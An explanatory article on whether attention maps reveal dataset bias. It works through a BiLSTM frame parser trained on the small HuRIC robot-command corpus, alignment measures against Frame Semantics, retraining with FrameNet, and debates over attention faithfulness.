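# Using attention maps to detect dataset bias in language-understanding models

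## What are attention maps, and how does a small training set bias a model?

An attention map shows how much weight a trained neural network gives to each part of its input. For a network that processes text, the parts are words, and the map is usually the sentence with darker shading on the words that carry more weight. Researchers use these maps to look for dataset bias, meaning patterns that a model learns from accidents of its training examples instead of from the task. Suppose a network has to recognise what a command asks for, and nearly all its weight falls on the word "the". Its answers may still be correct, but it has probably learned something other than what its builders intended. The map could also be misleading, which is why the method is contested.

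### From a sentence to an action

Semantic parsing turns a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning that a machine can act on. A household robot that hears "take the book from the table" needs something like take(book, table) before it can move. In *Mitigating Bias in Deep Nets with Knowledge Bases*, Mensio, Bastianelli and colleagues (2020) built a parser for such commands using a representation from Frame Semantics, a linguistic theory that describes actions and events as frames with named roles. The word that evokes a frame is called its lexical unit. In this command, the lexical unit "take" evokes the frame Taking, "the book" fills the role of Theme, the thing taken, and "from the table" fills the role of Origin.

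The parser has to pick the frame, find the stretches of words that fill roles, and label each stretch. Only the choice of frame matters for now. It is a classification task that takes one sentence and outputs one frame.

The verb alone does not always determine the frame. "Take the book to the table" belongs to the Bringing frame and has a Goal, whereas the other sentence has an Origin. The word "to" distinguishes the two commands, and Mensio and colleagues call such a word discriminant. A sound map may therefore highlight a preposition as well as a verb, so before calling a map wrong, one has to decide which words deserve the weight.

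### How attention gives each word a weight

Attention of this kind comes from machine translation. Earlier translation networks compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and quality dropped on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector per source word and used a new weighted mix of them for each word of the translation. Their plots of the weights showed English words aligned with their French counterparts, even where the order differs, as in "European Economic Area" and "zone économique européenne". Understandably, people began to read such plots as explanations.

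In a classifier the calculation runs as follows.

1. A BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions, produces a hidden state $h_i$ for each word. This is a vector that describes the word but also carries information from the words around it.
2. A small scoring network turns each hidden state into a single number, $e_i = v^\top \tanh(W h_i)$, where training sets the values of $v$ and $W$. The translation version adds a term for the state of the translation so far, $e_i = v^\top \tanh(W s + U h_i)$, and that sum gives additive attention its name. A classifier with a single output can do without the extra term.
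3. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, $a_i = \exp(e_i) / \sum_k \exp(e_k)$. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1.
4. The network forms the weighted sum $c = \sum_i a_i h_i$, and a final layer turns $c$ into a probability for each frame.

Training adjusts the scoring network jointly with the rest of the model, and only to make the correct frame more probable. No step specifies which words should get the weight.

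In this example, the command is "take the red shoes", the scores are invented, and each hidden state has only two numbers (real ones have hundreds). The first number represents evidence of the Taking frame, and the second represents evidence of another frame, Inspecting.

| Word | Score $e_i$ | $\exp(e_i)$ | Weight $a_i$ | Hidden state $h_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 | (0.9, 0.1) |
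| the | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 | (0.8, 0.3) |
| red | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 | (0.2, 0.5) |
| shoes | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 | (0.1, 0.7) |

The exponentials add up to 13.83, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The weighted sum is c = (0.67, 0.29), and the classifier picks Taking. The map shades "take" most darkly, which is what a linguist would want.

If all the weight moves to "the", the attention map changes completely. The sum becomes (0.8, 0.3), but the classifier still picks Taking, because the hidden state of "the" already contains much of what the BiLSTM read one word earlier. An attention weight applies to the hidden state at a position, and that state contains information about other words as well as the word there.

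Transformers, the networks behind current large language models, use self-attention. Each position has its own set of weights over all positions, so a sentence of n words yields n × n weights instead of n. Transformers repeat this in many parallel heads and successive layers, so no single set of weights connects the words to the output.

### Correlation, reliance and harm

Dataset-induced bias is a tendency that a model acquires because its training data over-represent some pattern. The pattern may or may not concern social groups. For example, a parser that has learned to associate "the" with Taking is biased in this sense. A shortcut is a feature the model relies on that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from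 moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by their position, so it did well on new images with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes moved.

A correlation in the data, a model's reliance on that correlation, and the harm that follows each need separate evidence, though writers on the subject often treat them as the same thing.

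A dataset can contain correlations that a model trained on it may not use. The standard examples come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. This should require reading the premise. Yet *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a classifier given only the hypotheses from SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, reached 61.6% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. So many of the labels can be predicted from the wording of the hypotheses alone. A model given both sentences scored 89.4% in the same experiment, but the hypothesis-only result does not show that this model got its answers the same way.

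Finding out whether a model relies on a pattern in its dataset requires an intervention. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) collected ten surface patterns that correlate with labels in MNLI, another inference dataset. They then had a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. BERT, an early transformer, relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar model trained more thoroughly, relied on six. Neither model relied on the pairing of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though this pattern multiplies the odds of its associated label by ten. A rewrite can change more than the targeted pattern, so the size of each effect is uncertain, but this does not easily explain the difference between the patterns present in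 the data and those the models relied on.

How much harm this bias does depends on where people use the model. Geirhos and colleagues cite a recruiting tool that Amazon trained on past hiring decisions and that came to prefer men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. Relying on similar cues in a parser used only in a laboratory hurts nobody, though the parser may still produce a wrong action when someone phrases a command differently.

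### Why small corpora are prone to shortcuts

Small datasets produce correlations by chance alone. If a dataset has two equally common labels, and a word unrelated to either occurs in five sentences, the chance that all five carry the same label is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16. A small corpus might well contain 300 such words, and about 19 of them would then look like perfect predictors. About 112 would appear with the same label in at least four of their five sentences.

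The problem nearly disappears when each word occurs 50 times. The chance that all 50 occurrences fall under one label is 2 × (1/2)⁵⁰, roughly two in a million billion, so the expected number of perfect predictors among 300 words is effectively zero. The expected number of words with at least 80% of their occurrences under one label is still only 0.007.

Having more labels reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. With sixteen equally common labels, a word that occurs only twice has the same 1/16 chance of looking like a perfect predictor of a label, and small corpora contain many such words. Attention scores can also be misleading for rare words. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) noticed that some very rare words received high importance scores by accident, so they added a penalty for low frequency.

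A chance correlation breaks down on new sentences, however, so testing on held-out data exposes a model that depends on it. Geirhos and colleagues call features that fail this test overfitting features, and reserve the word "shortcut" for features that pass it and fail only on data of a different kind. The definition of "shortcut" above covers both types of feature. But if a model scores well on held-out sentences from a small corpus, chance correlations cannot explain the score, and any shortcut the model uses must rest on a pattern that runs through the whole corpus.

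Such patterns come from the way people collect data. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) models this as biased selection. An annotator draws examples from an unbiased pool, and if a certain word appears with the "wrong" label, the annotator rejects the example with probability r. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, a fraction 1/(2 − r) have the other label. With r = 0.5, that fraction is two thirds, however much data the annotator collects.

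Their test asks whether a word's share is too high for chance. Let $\hat p$ be the observed share of one label among the $n$ occurrences of the word, and $p_0$ the share to expect if the word carried no information (1/2 for two balanced labels, 1/3 for three). Then

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

and a large z counts against chance. Testing thousands of words will throw up some large values anyway, so Gardner and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of words. For the 28,000 words of SNLI and an error rate of 1%, z must exceed about 5. Very many words did. Some were the expected giveaways, such as "nobody" for contradiction, but the highest values for the neutral label belonged to "for" and "to", common words with only a slight lean.

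The test is less likely to detect a biased word in a small corpus. A word that appears with one label two-thirds of the time has z = 2.4 after 50 occurrences and 7.5 after 500, so the test catches it only in the larger corpus. In the 300-word example above, a word with fewer than fifteen occurrences can't reach the test's threshold, even if they all have the same label. If the test flags no words in a small corpus, the corpus may be too small for the test to detect bias.

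Gardner and colleagues tested whether models absorb these leanings by feeding single words to trained classifiers. In a model trained on SNLI, the 50 words with the highest z for a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points over the 50 with the lowest. On RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was only 2 points. They attribute the smaller difference to the smaller dataset, which fits their theory, but the two experiments also used different models, and single words are unusual inputs for a classifier. If they are right, the persistent kind of bias has a greater effect in large datasets, and small datasets are worse only because they have more sampling accidents and narrower coverage.

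Researchers disagree about what a significant correlation between a single word and a label means. Gardner and colleagues consider every such correlation spurious because meaning depends on context, and even "amazing" can appear in a scathing review. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this groups together different kinds of correlation. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with praise, but changing "pizza" to "movie" preserves the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that a word-label correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be spurious in the causal sense, and that only knowledge of the task can show which correlated features are spurious. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) likewise separates words that are irrelevant to the label from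 words that affect it without determining it.

Eisenstein's position seems more useful for reading attention maps. The "to" in "take the book to the table" correlates with the Bringing frame but does not determine it, since "listen to the radio" also contains "to" and does not involve bringing. Still, a parser that ignored the word would be worse. Frame Semantics provides the task knowledge in this case, and without something like it there is no basis for calling a dark patch on a map good or bad.

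### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used to reach its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The judge would be better off with no explanation than with a convincing one that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

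They therefore argue that human opinion cannot establish faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. They treat a heat-map as a claim about which words mattered, and think it should be tested like any other claim. They do not expect any method to be faithful everywhere, and prefer to ask how faithful it is for a given model, task or type of input.

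The plausibility of an attention map is not enough to tell whether a model is biased. If a map puts all its weight on "the", it is implausible, but the fault may lie with either the model or the map. Even when a map plausibly puts its weight on "take", the model may be relying on a shortcut that the map doesn't show.

### Two other ways to measure a word's importance

Researchers therefore compare attention weights with measures that do not depend on them. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records how the output changes. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability for label $y$ given sentence $x$, the importance of word $i$ is

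$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence without that word. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, use a variant based on the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. They found it handy for tracing errors, since removing a word sometimes improves the prediction. Their sentiment classifier did better on "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" without "bonehead". The method has two obvious weaknesses. A sentence with a hole in it may resemble nothing in the training data, so that the output moves for that reason alone, and where two words each suffice for the answer, deleting either one changes nothing.

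Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, leaves the sentence whole. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input number changes. The method starts from an empty input $x'$, for text usually a vector of zeros in place of every word, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and adds up the gradients on the way:

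$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output and $x_i$ is one of the numbers that represent a word. Adding the results for all of a word's numbers gives the word's score. Between 20 and 300 steps along the line are usually enough to approximate the integral.

The path matters because the gradient at the end point alone can miss an input's influence. For example, a function might rise steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stay flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, but its average gradient along the path from 0 to 2 is ½. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the empty one. Attention weights, by contrast, always add up to 1, regardless of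 the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. Most scores were as expected, with "how many" indicating a numeric answer. But in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?" the name "charles" counted as a trigger for a yes-or-no answer, which looks very much like an accident of the training questions. The scores also depend on the choice of starting point, and a row of zero vectors doesn't correspond to any real sentence.

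## What did attention reveal about a parser trained on 526 robot commands?

Mensio and colleagues compared their robot parser's attention weights with Frame Semantics, in which each frame has a known evoking word. The parser picked the right frame for about 96% of commands, but it gave the evoking word the highest weight in only 11% of them. They concluded that the parser was following accidental patterns in a small corpus and tried to correct this with more data.

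### The commands

Bastianelli, Castellucci and colleagues (2014) introduced the Human Robot Interaction Corpus in *HuRIC*. It is a set of recorded robot commands with transcriptions, grammatical annotation and frames. Large general-purpose resources already existed, but a system that learns from one kind of text is, in their words, "strongly biased by the employed data" and does much worse on another kind.

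The version of HuRIC used to train the parser has 526 sentences, with 585 occurrences of 16 frame types. Mensio and colleagues split the few sentences with more than one frame so that each example had only one. Each frame has about 36 examples on average, though the distribution is probably very uneven. In the Semantic Analytics Group's *Human Robot Interaction Corpus (HuRIC 2.1)*, a later release with 656 English sentences and 18 frames, Bringing occurs 153 times, Taking 80, Inspecting 29 and Manipulation only 5.

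The attention weights can be compared with the annotation only because it marks the lexical unit of every frame. Some commands are ambiguous from their wording alone. "Take the mug next to the keyboard" is a Taking command if the mug is already beside the keyboard, and a Bringing command if it is somewhere else. HuRIC 2.1 therefore pairs each command with a map of the objects in the house.

In *Structured Learning for Context-aware Spoken Language Understanding of Robotic Commands*, Vanzo, Croce and colleagues (2017) measured how much the robot's map helps. Their parser, built on support vector machines (an older kind of classifier), identified frames with an F-measure of 94.37% from the words alone and 96.29% when the map was added. The F-measure combines precision, the share of predicted frames that are right, with recall, the share of true frames that the parser finds. It is close to accuracy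 when every sentence has one frame. Without the map, confusion over "take" was one of the most frequent errors. Mensio and colleagues' parser reads only words, so it has to guess at such commands, however it distributes its attention.

### The parser

The parser first represents each word with a GloVe vector, a list of numbers computed beforehand from a large amount of web text. Three layers follow, one for each part of the task.

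1. A BiLSTM with the attention calculation described earlier chooses the frame.
2. Another recurrent layer marks each word as the beginning of a role-filling stretch, the inside of one, or neither. In "take the red shoes", "the" begins a stretch and "red" and "shoes" continue it.
3. The last layer names the role of each stretch, using the output of the layer below and a direct connection from the BiLSTM.

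All of Mensio and colleagues' attention results concern the choice of frame. They left the upper layers' own self-attention for later work.

The parser's scores come from five-fold cross-validation, which splits the corpus into five parts and tests each part with a parser trained on the other four. The parser scored 96.33% on frames. Given correct input from the previous step, it scored 94.35% on finding the stretches and 91.77% on naming their roles. An earlier parser that also used information about the room scored 94.67% on frames, 90.74% on stretches and 94.93% on roles.

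The advantage on frames is too small to matter much. *A Multi-layer LSTM-based Approach for Robot Command Interaction Modeling* (Mensio, Bastianelli and colleagues, 2018) reported 94.44% for a three-layer parser of the same design on practically the same corpus. Still, a score in the mid-nineties on unseen commands, with 16 frames to choose from, would normally satisfy a developer. Always choosing the most common frame in HuRIC 2.1 would be right about 20% of the time.

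### Measuring agreement with the theory

HuRIC's labels follow Frame Semantics, so Mensio and colleagues assumed that a parser that learned them properly would also learn the theory, or something close to it. Its attention should then give more weight to the words that matter under the theory. If other words get more weight, they argued, the parser may be following statistical patterns unrelated to the theory, and an explanation based on its attention would also be incorrect.

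This assumption is easy to challenge because training rewards only the correct frame. But unlike most readings of heat-maps, it produces a prediction that can be proved wrong.

Their first measure, which they call LU-alignment, is the share of sentences in which the most-attended word is the lexical unit:

$$A_{LU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I\Big(\arg\max_{w \in S_i} a(w) = \hat{w}_i\Big)$$

Here $S_i$ is the i-th of $N$ sentences, $\hat{w}_i$ is its lexical unit, $a(w)$ is the attention weight of word $w$, and $I$ is 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise.

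LU-alignment gives no credit for attention to a discriminant word such as "to". Mensio and colleagues therefore annotated the discriminant words in every sentence and defined a discriminant alignment, $A_D$. Let $g_j$ be 1 if word $j$ is discriminant, and let $c_j$ be 1 if its attention weight is at least 0.01. For a sentence of $m$ words,

$$P = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j g_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j g_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} g_j}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

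and $A_D$ is the average of $F$ over all sentences. The lexical unit presumably counts as discriminant too, since "take the red shoes" would otherwise contain no word to find.

For example, in "take the jar to the table of the kitchen", the parser gave "to" a weight of 0.75 and "table" a weight of 0.11. It gave "of" and the last two occurrences of "the" between 0.01 and 0.06 each, and every other word, including "take", less than 0.01. Five words pass the threshold, but only one of them, "to", is among the two that should, so P is 1/5, R is 1/2 and F is 0.29. The parser correctly chose Bringing.

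This sentence's score depends a lot on the threshold. Three-quarters of the weight is on a word that does decide the frame, but the sentence scores badly because small amounts fall on four other words. With a threshold of 0.2, P would be 1 and F would be 0.67. Mensio and colleagues chose 0.01 to filter out noise and left a proper study of the threshold to future work.

### Is 11% better than chance?

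Over the whole corpus, LU-alignment was 11.17% and discriminant alignment was 20.53%. These figures need a baseline, because a low score could mean that attention picks out the right words only weakly or not at all.

A word picked at random from an m-word command has a 1/m chance of being the lexical unit. The seven example commands that Mensio and colleagues print have four to nine words, so random picking would succeed between 11% and 25% of the time, and 16% on average. The parser's 11.17% is about what random picking would achieve if every command had nine words. Always choosing the first word would be right for six of the seven examples.

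The comparison is similar for discriminant alignment. If a parser spread its attention evenly, every word in a sentence of this length would pass the 0.01 threshold. If g of the command's m words were discriminant, recall would be 1, precision would be g/m, and F would be 2g/(m + g). That gives 44% for a seven-word command with two discriminant words and 20% for a nine-word command with one. The parser's 20.53% is near the bottom of this range, so evenly spread attention would probably have scored higher.

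Both results suggest that the attention weight falls on the theory's words less often than it would by chance. Mensio and colleagues examined the maps and found the weight concentrated on recurrent words that don't help distinguish frames. In a typical example, "Get the dishes from the dining room", the first "the" received a weight of 0.908 and "get" received 0.001, though the parser still correctly chose the Taking frame.

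### From "take" to "inspect"

Their best evidence that the parser itself is flawed, and not just the attention map, comes from two commands that differ in one word.

| | "take the red shoes" | "inspect the red shoes" |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the verb | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Weight on "the" | 0.627 | 0.214 |
| Weight on "red" | 0.371 | 0.716 |
| Weight on "shoes" | 0 | 0 |
| Correct frame | Taking | Inspecting |
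| Frame chosen | Taking | Taking |

Almost all the attention weight in "take the red shoes" is on "the" and "red", which have nothing to do with taking. If the parser relies on them, changing the verb should make little difference. A counterfactual swap tests this by changing one word of the input to check whether the output changes as it should. The parser still chose Taking for "inspect the red shoes". The attention map suggested which word to change, but the wrong answer is evidence against the parser regardless of the attention weights.

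Such an error might come from HuRIC's composition. In HuRIC 2.1, all 80 Taking commands name the thing to take, and at least 54 of them contain little else besides the verb. At least 38 commands for Locating, the frame for finding things, have the same verb-and-object pattern, as do at least 12 for Inspecting. Taking is therefore a good guess when a command has an object and no destination. These counts come from a later release, and the parser may have learned some other regularity, but a preference for Taking in such commands would explain the mistake. Cross-validation would not reveal this preference, because the held-out commands share the same imbalance.

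However, the parser can't be ignoring verbs altogether. If it answered Taking for every command that had only a verb and an object, it would get at least 50 of the 762 frames in HuRIC 2.1 wrong, or 6.6%, but its actual error rate on the earlier version of HuRIC was below 4%. The nouns might help a little, but people ask robots to find and fetch much the same things. Information about the verb presumably reaches the classifier through the hidden states of other words. Mensio and colleagues found in 2018 that the three-layer parser detected frames about as well without attention.

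The result of the swap has another possible explanation. "Inspect" belongs to a frame with few examples, and the parser may not have learned the word. A parser that relied heavily on verbs but didn't know this one would also fall back on a common frame. Telling the two explanations apart would require more than one pair of sentences, including swaps to well-represented verbs, such as "find the red shoes", and swaps that kept "take" but replaced "the red".

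Two other commands show how little we can conclude from the attention map alone. In "take the jar to the table of the kitchen", the weight on "to" was 0.75 and the parser correctly chose Bringing. In "robot please take the mug to the sink", the weight on "to" was even higher, at 0.91, but the parser wrongly chose Taking. Mensio and colleagues attribute the error to the lack of weight on the lexical unit, "take", but its weight was 0.0004 in this command and 0 in the one the parser got right.

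The printed examples also overrepresent errors. The parser chose the wrong frame in three of the seven, compared with about one command in 27 across the corpus. That is reasonable for an error analysis, but readers can't tell from these examples how often a strange attention map accompanies a wrong answer.

### Retraining with FrameNet

If HuRIC is too small and uneven for a parser to learn the theory from it, more examples should help. FrameNet is a large collection of written English sentences annotated with the same kind of frames. Mensio and colleagues took all its examples of the frames that also occur in HuRIC, 6,814 in total, or about 425 per frame. They trained one parser on these examples alone and tested it on all of HuRIC. They trained another on these examples plus four-fifths of HuRIC and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating through the five parts as before.

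| | HuRIC only | FrameNet only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the frame | 96.33% | 68.06% | 87.60% |
| Finding role-filling stretches | 93.57% | 77.14% | 81.27% |
| Naming the roles | 87.22% | 62.70% | 72.44% |
| LU-alignment | 11.17% | 93.92% | 51.31% |
| Discriminant alignment | 20.53% | 84.64% | 50.83% |

In this table, each step works from the parser's own output for the previous one, so errors accumulate.

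The FrameNet parser's attention agrees almost perfectly with the theory, but its answers are much worse. In "get the dishes from the dining room", it put 0.994 of its attention on "get", in line with the theory, but chose the frame Entering. This may be because "get" often describes movement in written English, as in "get into the car". For "look for the wrench in the bathroom", it put 0.9999 on "look" and chose Perception_active, the frame for looking at something, even though the command is to search for the wrench.

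Mensio and colleagues print this parser's attention for five commands. The parser got all five wrong, and in four of them it put the highest weight on the lexical unit. Some of the mistakes are understandable, since a parser that puts no weight on "to" may well confuse Taking with Bringing. The polite opening of "robot please take the mug to the sink" also seems to have caused trouble, since "please" got as much weight as "take" and the parser chose Following. Polite requests like this are rare in written text.

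The parser interpreted the same five commands correctly with both corpora. The jar sentence shows how the attention changed and how differently the two measures reflect it.

| Training data | Weight on "take" | Weight on "to" | Frame chosen | Counts towards LU-alignment | F for discriminant words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRIC only | 0 | 0.75 | Bringing (right) | no | 0.29 |
| FrameNet only | 0.94 | 0 | Taking (wrong) | yes | 0.50 |
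| Both | 0.09 | 0.91 | Bringing (right) | no | 1.00 |

LU-alignment gives credit only to the parser that made the mistake. So part of the fall from 93.92% to 51.31% when HuRIC is added to the training data may reflect an improvement, with attention moving from an ambiguous verb to the preposition that resolves it. Such shifts can't explain the whole fall, because discriminant alignment, which gives credit for them, also fell, from 84.64% to 50.83%. The five printed commands would average about 90% on that measure, so the parser's attention must align much less well on the rest of the corpus.

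Mensio and colleagues describe the combined parser as an encouraging trade-off, but it more than triples the share of wrong frames, from under 4% to over 12%. Their test can't show the parser's full benefit because the held-out commands also come from HuRIC and share its imbalances. A parser that stopped exploiting those imbalances would lose points on this test and gain nothing. A fairer test would use commands that don't follow HuRIC's patterns. "Inspect the red shoes" was an obvious candidate, but Mensio and colleagues give no result for it from either of the retrained parsers.

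### Where did the bias come from?

Mensio and colleagues attribute the low LU-alignment to HuRIC's small size and narrow domain. Their experiment does show that the training data strongly affect where the attention falls. LU-alignment rose from 11% to 94% when the training data changed, even though the parser's design stayed the same and the test commands came from the same corpus. The low figure is therefore not a fixed property of this kind of network.

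It is much harder to say which feature of the data moved the attention. FrameNet supplied about twelve times as many examples, but it also replaced spoken commands with written prose and brought in different verbs, topics and sentence structures.

Sentence length is a plausible explanation for the odd attention maps, and it has little to do with bias. One of the FrameNet examples for Taking is a 23-word sentence about an unpaid loan from a rancher, in which "took" is the sixteenth word. The sentence also contains other events, including the default on the loan, so the parser has to find the right verb to label it correctly. A four-word command has only one verb, and no word is more than three places away from it. A parser can label such a command correctly without learning to locate the verb, so its attention weights may end up almost anywhere. On this account, the parser learned to search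 for verbs from FrameNet, and the earlier maps looked odd because short commands had never required it to.

The combined parser provides some evidence that HuRIC's small size is not the main cause. About 470 of its roughly 7,280 training examples, or 6%, came from HuRIC, and adding them lowered LU-alignment by 43 points. If a shortage of examples were the only problem, adding a few hundred to several thousand should not have lowered alignment. Something about the commands themselves seems to draw attention away from the lexical unit, perhaps their imbalance, their brevity or the importance of prepositions in them. Mensio and colleagues also suspected HuRIC of "introducing some noise".

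A few more training runs would have narrowed this down. Training on only 585 FrameNet examples would show whether alignment stays high in a small corpus of prose, and training on several thousand new commands in HuRIC's style would show whether it stays low in a large corpus of commands. Mensio and colleagues planned a related experiment in which they would mix the two corpora in gradually changing proportions and track accuracy and alignment.

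They also didn't compare parsers that started from different random values. Two networks with the same design and data can reach similar accuracy with different internal weights, so some of the preference for "the" could be specific to particular training runs. Cross-validation partly guards against this, because the 11.17% pools five separately trained parsers, but the paper doesn't give figures for each fold. For their own parser, Vanzo and colleagues reported a standard deviation between folds of 1 to 1.6 points in frame detection. A gap of 80 points in alignment is far too large to come from variation of that order, though the finer details of individual maps are less certain.

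Mensio and colleagues call their results preliminary. The swap gives reason to suspect that the parser handles some commands by their general shape, and the alignment scores show that its attention doesn't follow Frame Semantics. Very few sentences support a link between those two findings.

### Later parsers for the same commands

Researchers have since applied much larger models to HuRIC, all pretrained on huge amounts of other text. If the small corpus was the problem, one might expect pretraining to solve it, because these models have already learned what "inspect" means before they are trained on the commands.

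Hromei, Croce and Basili used BART, a transformer that turns one text into another, in *Grounding end-to-end Architectures for Semantic Role Labeling in Human Robot Interaction* (2022). They added a short description of the room to each command, for example, that the book is near the table, and trained BART to write out the frame and its roles. Its best score on frames was 92.40%, below the 96.33% of the much smaller LSTM parser, though the corpus was larger and the task was harder because the model also had to identify the actual objects in the room. They credit attention with linking words to the right objects, but their evidence is the accuracy of the output, and they did not measure the attention weights.

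An Italian version followed in 2023, when Hromei, Croce and Basili's *Grounded language Understanding via Transformers in Italian for Human-Robot Interaction* reported 96.86% on frames with an Italian variant of BART. That figure may be too high, because the model may have seen close copies of many test commands during training. They tested on HuRIC's 241 Italian commands, nearly all translated from English, and added machine translations of all 656 English commands to the training data. They describe no step to remove the counterparts of the test commands.

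Even so, it chose Bringing instead of Giving for "dammi le chiavi per favore" ("give me the keys, please"). Only five of the 241 Italian commands belong to Giving, and Bringing is the most common frame in the corpus. As with "inspect the red shoes", the parser replaced a rare frame with a common one that fits the same kind of sentence. This mistake would matter less, because a robot would do much the same thing under either frame.

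The best frame score comes from a model that takes both text and images as input. Hromei, Scaiella and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Semantic Role Labelling from Synthetic Multimodal Data for Situated Robot Commands*, generated images for 619 of HuRIC's commands and trained MiniCPM-V, which scored 97.69% on frames. Without training on the corpus, the same model scored 62.39%.

The 35-point difference suggests that HuRIC's quirks still matter after pretraining. The model still had to learn how HuRIC assigns frames from a few hundred commands, and it could have learned the corpus's imbalances too. The test commands came from the same collection. Pictures might reduce the problem by giving the model a legitimate way to tell Taking from Bringing. They might also add to it, because the image generator worked from the annotated interpretation and could have left other clues to the answer.

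Large language models have struggled more with the form of the answer. In *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models*, Huo, Gnanasambandam and Zhang (2026) tested Llama-3-8B, a small model by current standards, on 66 HuRIC commands. They counted an answer as correct only if the frame and every role matched exactly, a far stricter test than scoring the frame alone. The model got none right before training on HuRIC and 24 afterwards. When they added a grammar that checked its output and prompted the model to correct errors, it got 32.

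In 16 of the 66 cases, even the combined system produced no usable frame. Huo and colleagues partly blame the questions and polite requests in HuRIC, which the model can mistake for conversation and reply to conversationally. They suggest collecting more imperative commands or rewriting polite ones before the model reads them. Either change would probably raise the score, but people do make polite requests of robots, and a model trained only on blunt imperatives would have one more accidental pattern to rely on.

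None of these later studies repeated the alignment measures, so it is unknown whether better HuRIC parsers attend more to lexical units. The room maps would also allow a cleaner test than the red-shoes swap. An experimenter could keep the command "take the mug next to the keyboard" unchanged, move the mug on the map, and check whether the frame changes from Taking to Bringing. A parser that relied only on the pattern of words would choose the same frame both times.

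## Does a high attention weight show that the model used the word?

A high attention weight doesn't by itself show that the model used the word, at least in a recurrent network like the robot parser. The weight measures how much of the hidden state at the word's position goes into the final sum, but that hidden state may depend more on other words than on the word itself. In 2019 several groups tested how serious this problem is, mostly on BiLSTM classifiers, and drew conflicting conclusions.

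### What the weight on "the" may carry

In "take the red shoes", the hidden state at "the" also contains some information about "take". A parser that puts a high attention weight on "the" may therefore be using that position to get information about the verb. The attention map would then look absurd even though the parser used the right word.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, recall that attention in machine translation networks sometimes pointed one word away from the correct one, because a recurrent encoder can shift a word's information to its neighbour. Some of the robot parser's maps look like this. In both "take the red shoes" and "get the dishes from the dining room", the word with the most weight is the "the" directly after the verb. LU-alignment counts these cases as failures, so a version that also accepted the next word would show how many of the parser's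 apparent failures are shifts of this kind. A shift can't explain the parser's answer to "inspect the red shoes", though, because the frame should have changed if "the" had carried information about a verb that the parser understood.

A little algebra from Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, makes clear when the weights stop mattering. Suppose the final layer gives a label the score $w^\top c + b$, where $c$ is the weighted sum of hidden states. Since the attention weights add up to 1,

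$$w^\top c + b = \sum_i a_i\,(w^\top h_i + b) = \sum_i a_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the score the label would get if all the attention weight were on the hidden state at word $i$. The output is therefore a weighted average of these scores.

In the invented example for "take the red shoes", subtracting the evidence for Inspecting from the evidence for Taking gives 0.8 for "take", 0.5 for "the", −0.3 for "red" and −0.6 for "shoes". The weighted average is 0.38, so the classifier picks Taking. Moving all the weight to "shoes" would change the answer. If the BiLSTM had instead spread information about the verb so evenly that every position scored about 0.4, the average would be about 0.4 whatever the weights, and the map would not show what decided the frame.

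In the same formula, position $i$ contributes $a_i z_i$, but the map displays only $a_i$. A position with a large weight can therefore contribute almost nothing if its score $z_i$ is near zero. *Warranted Attention* (2026) likewise distinguishes the proportion read from an item, which the weight gives, from how strongly that information supports a particular prediction.

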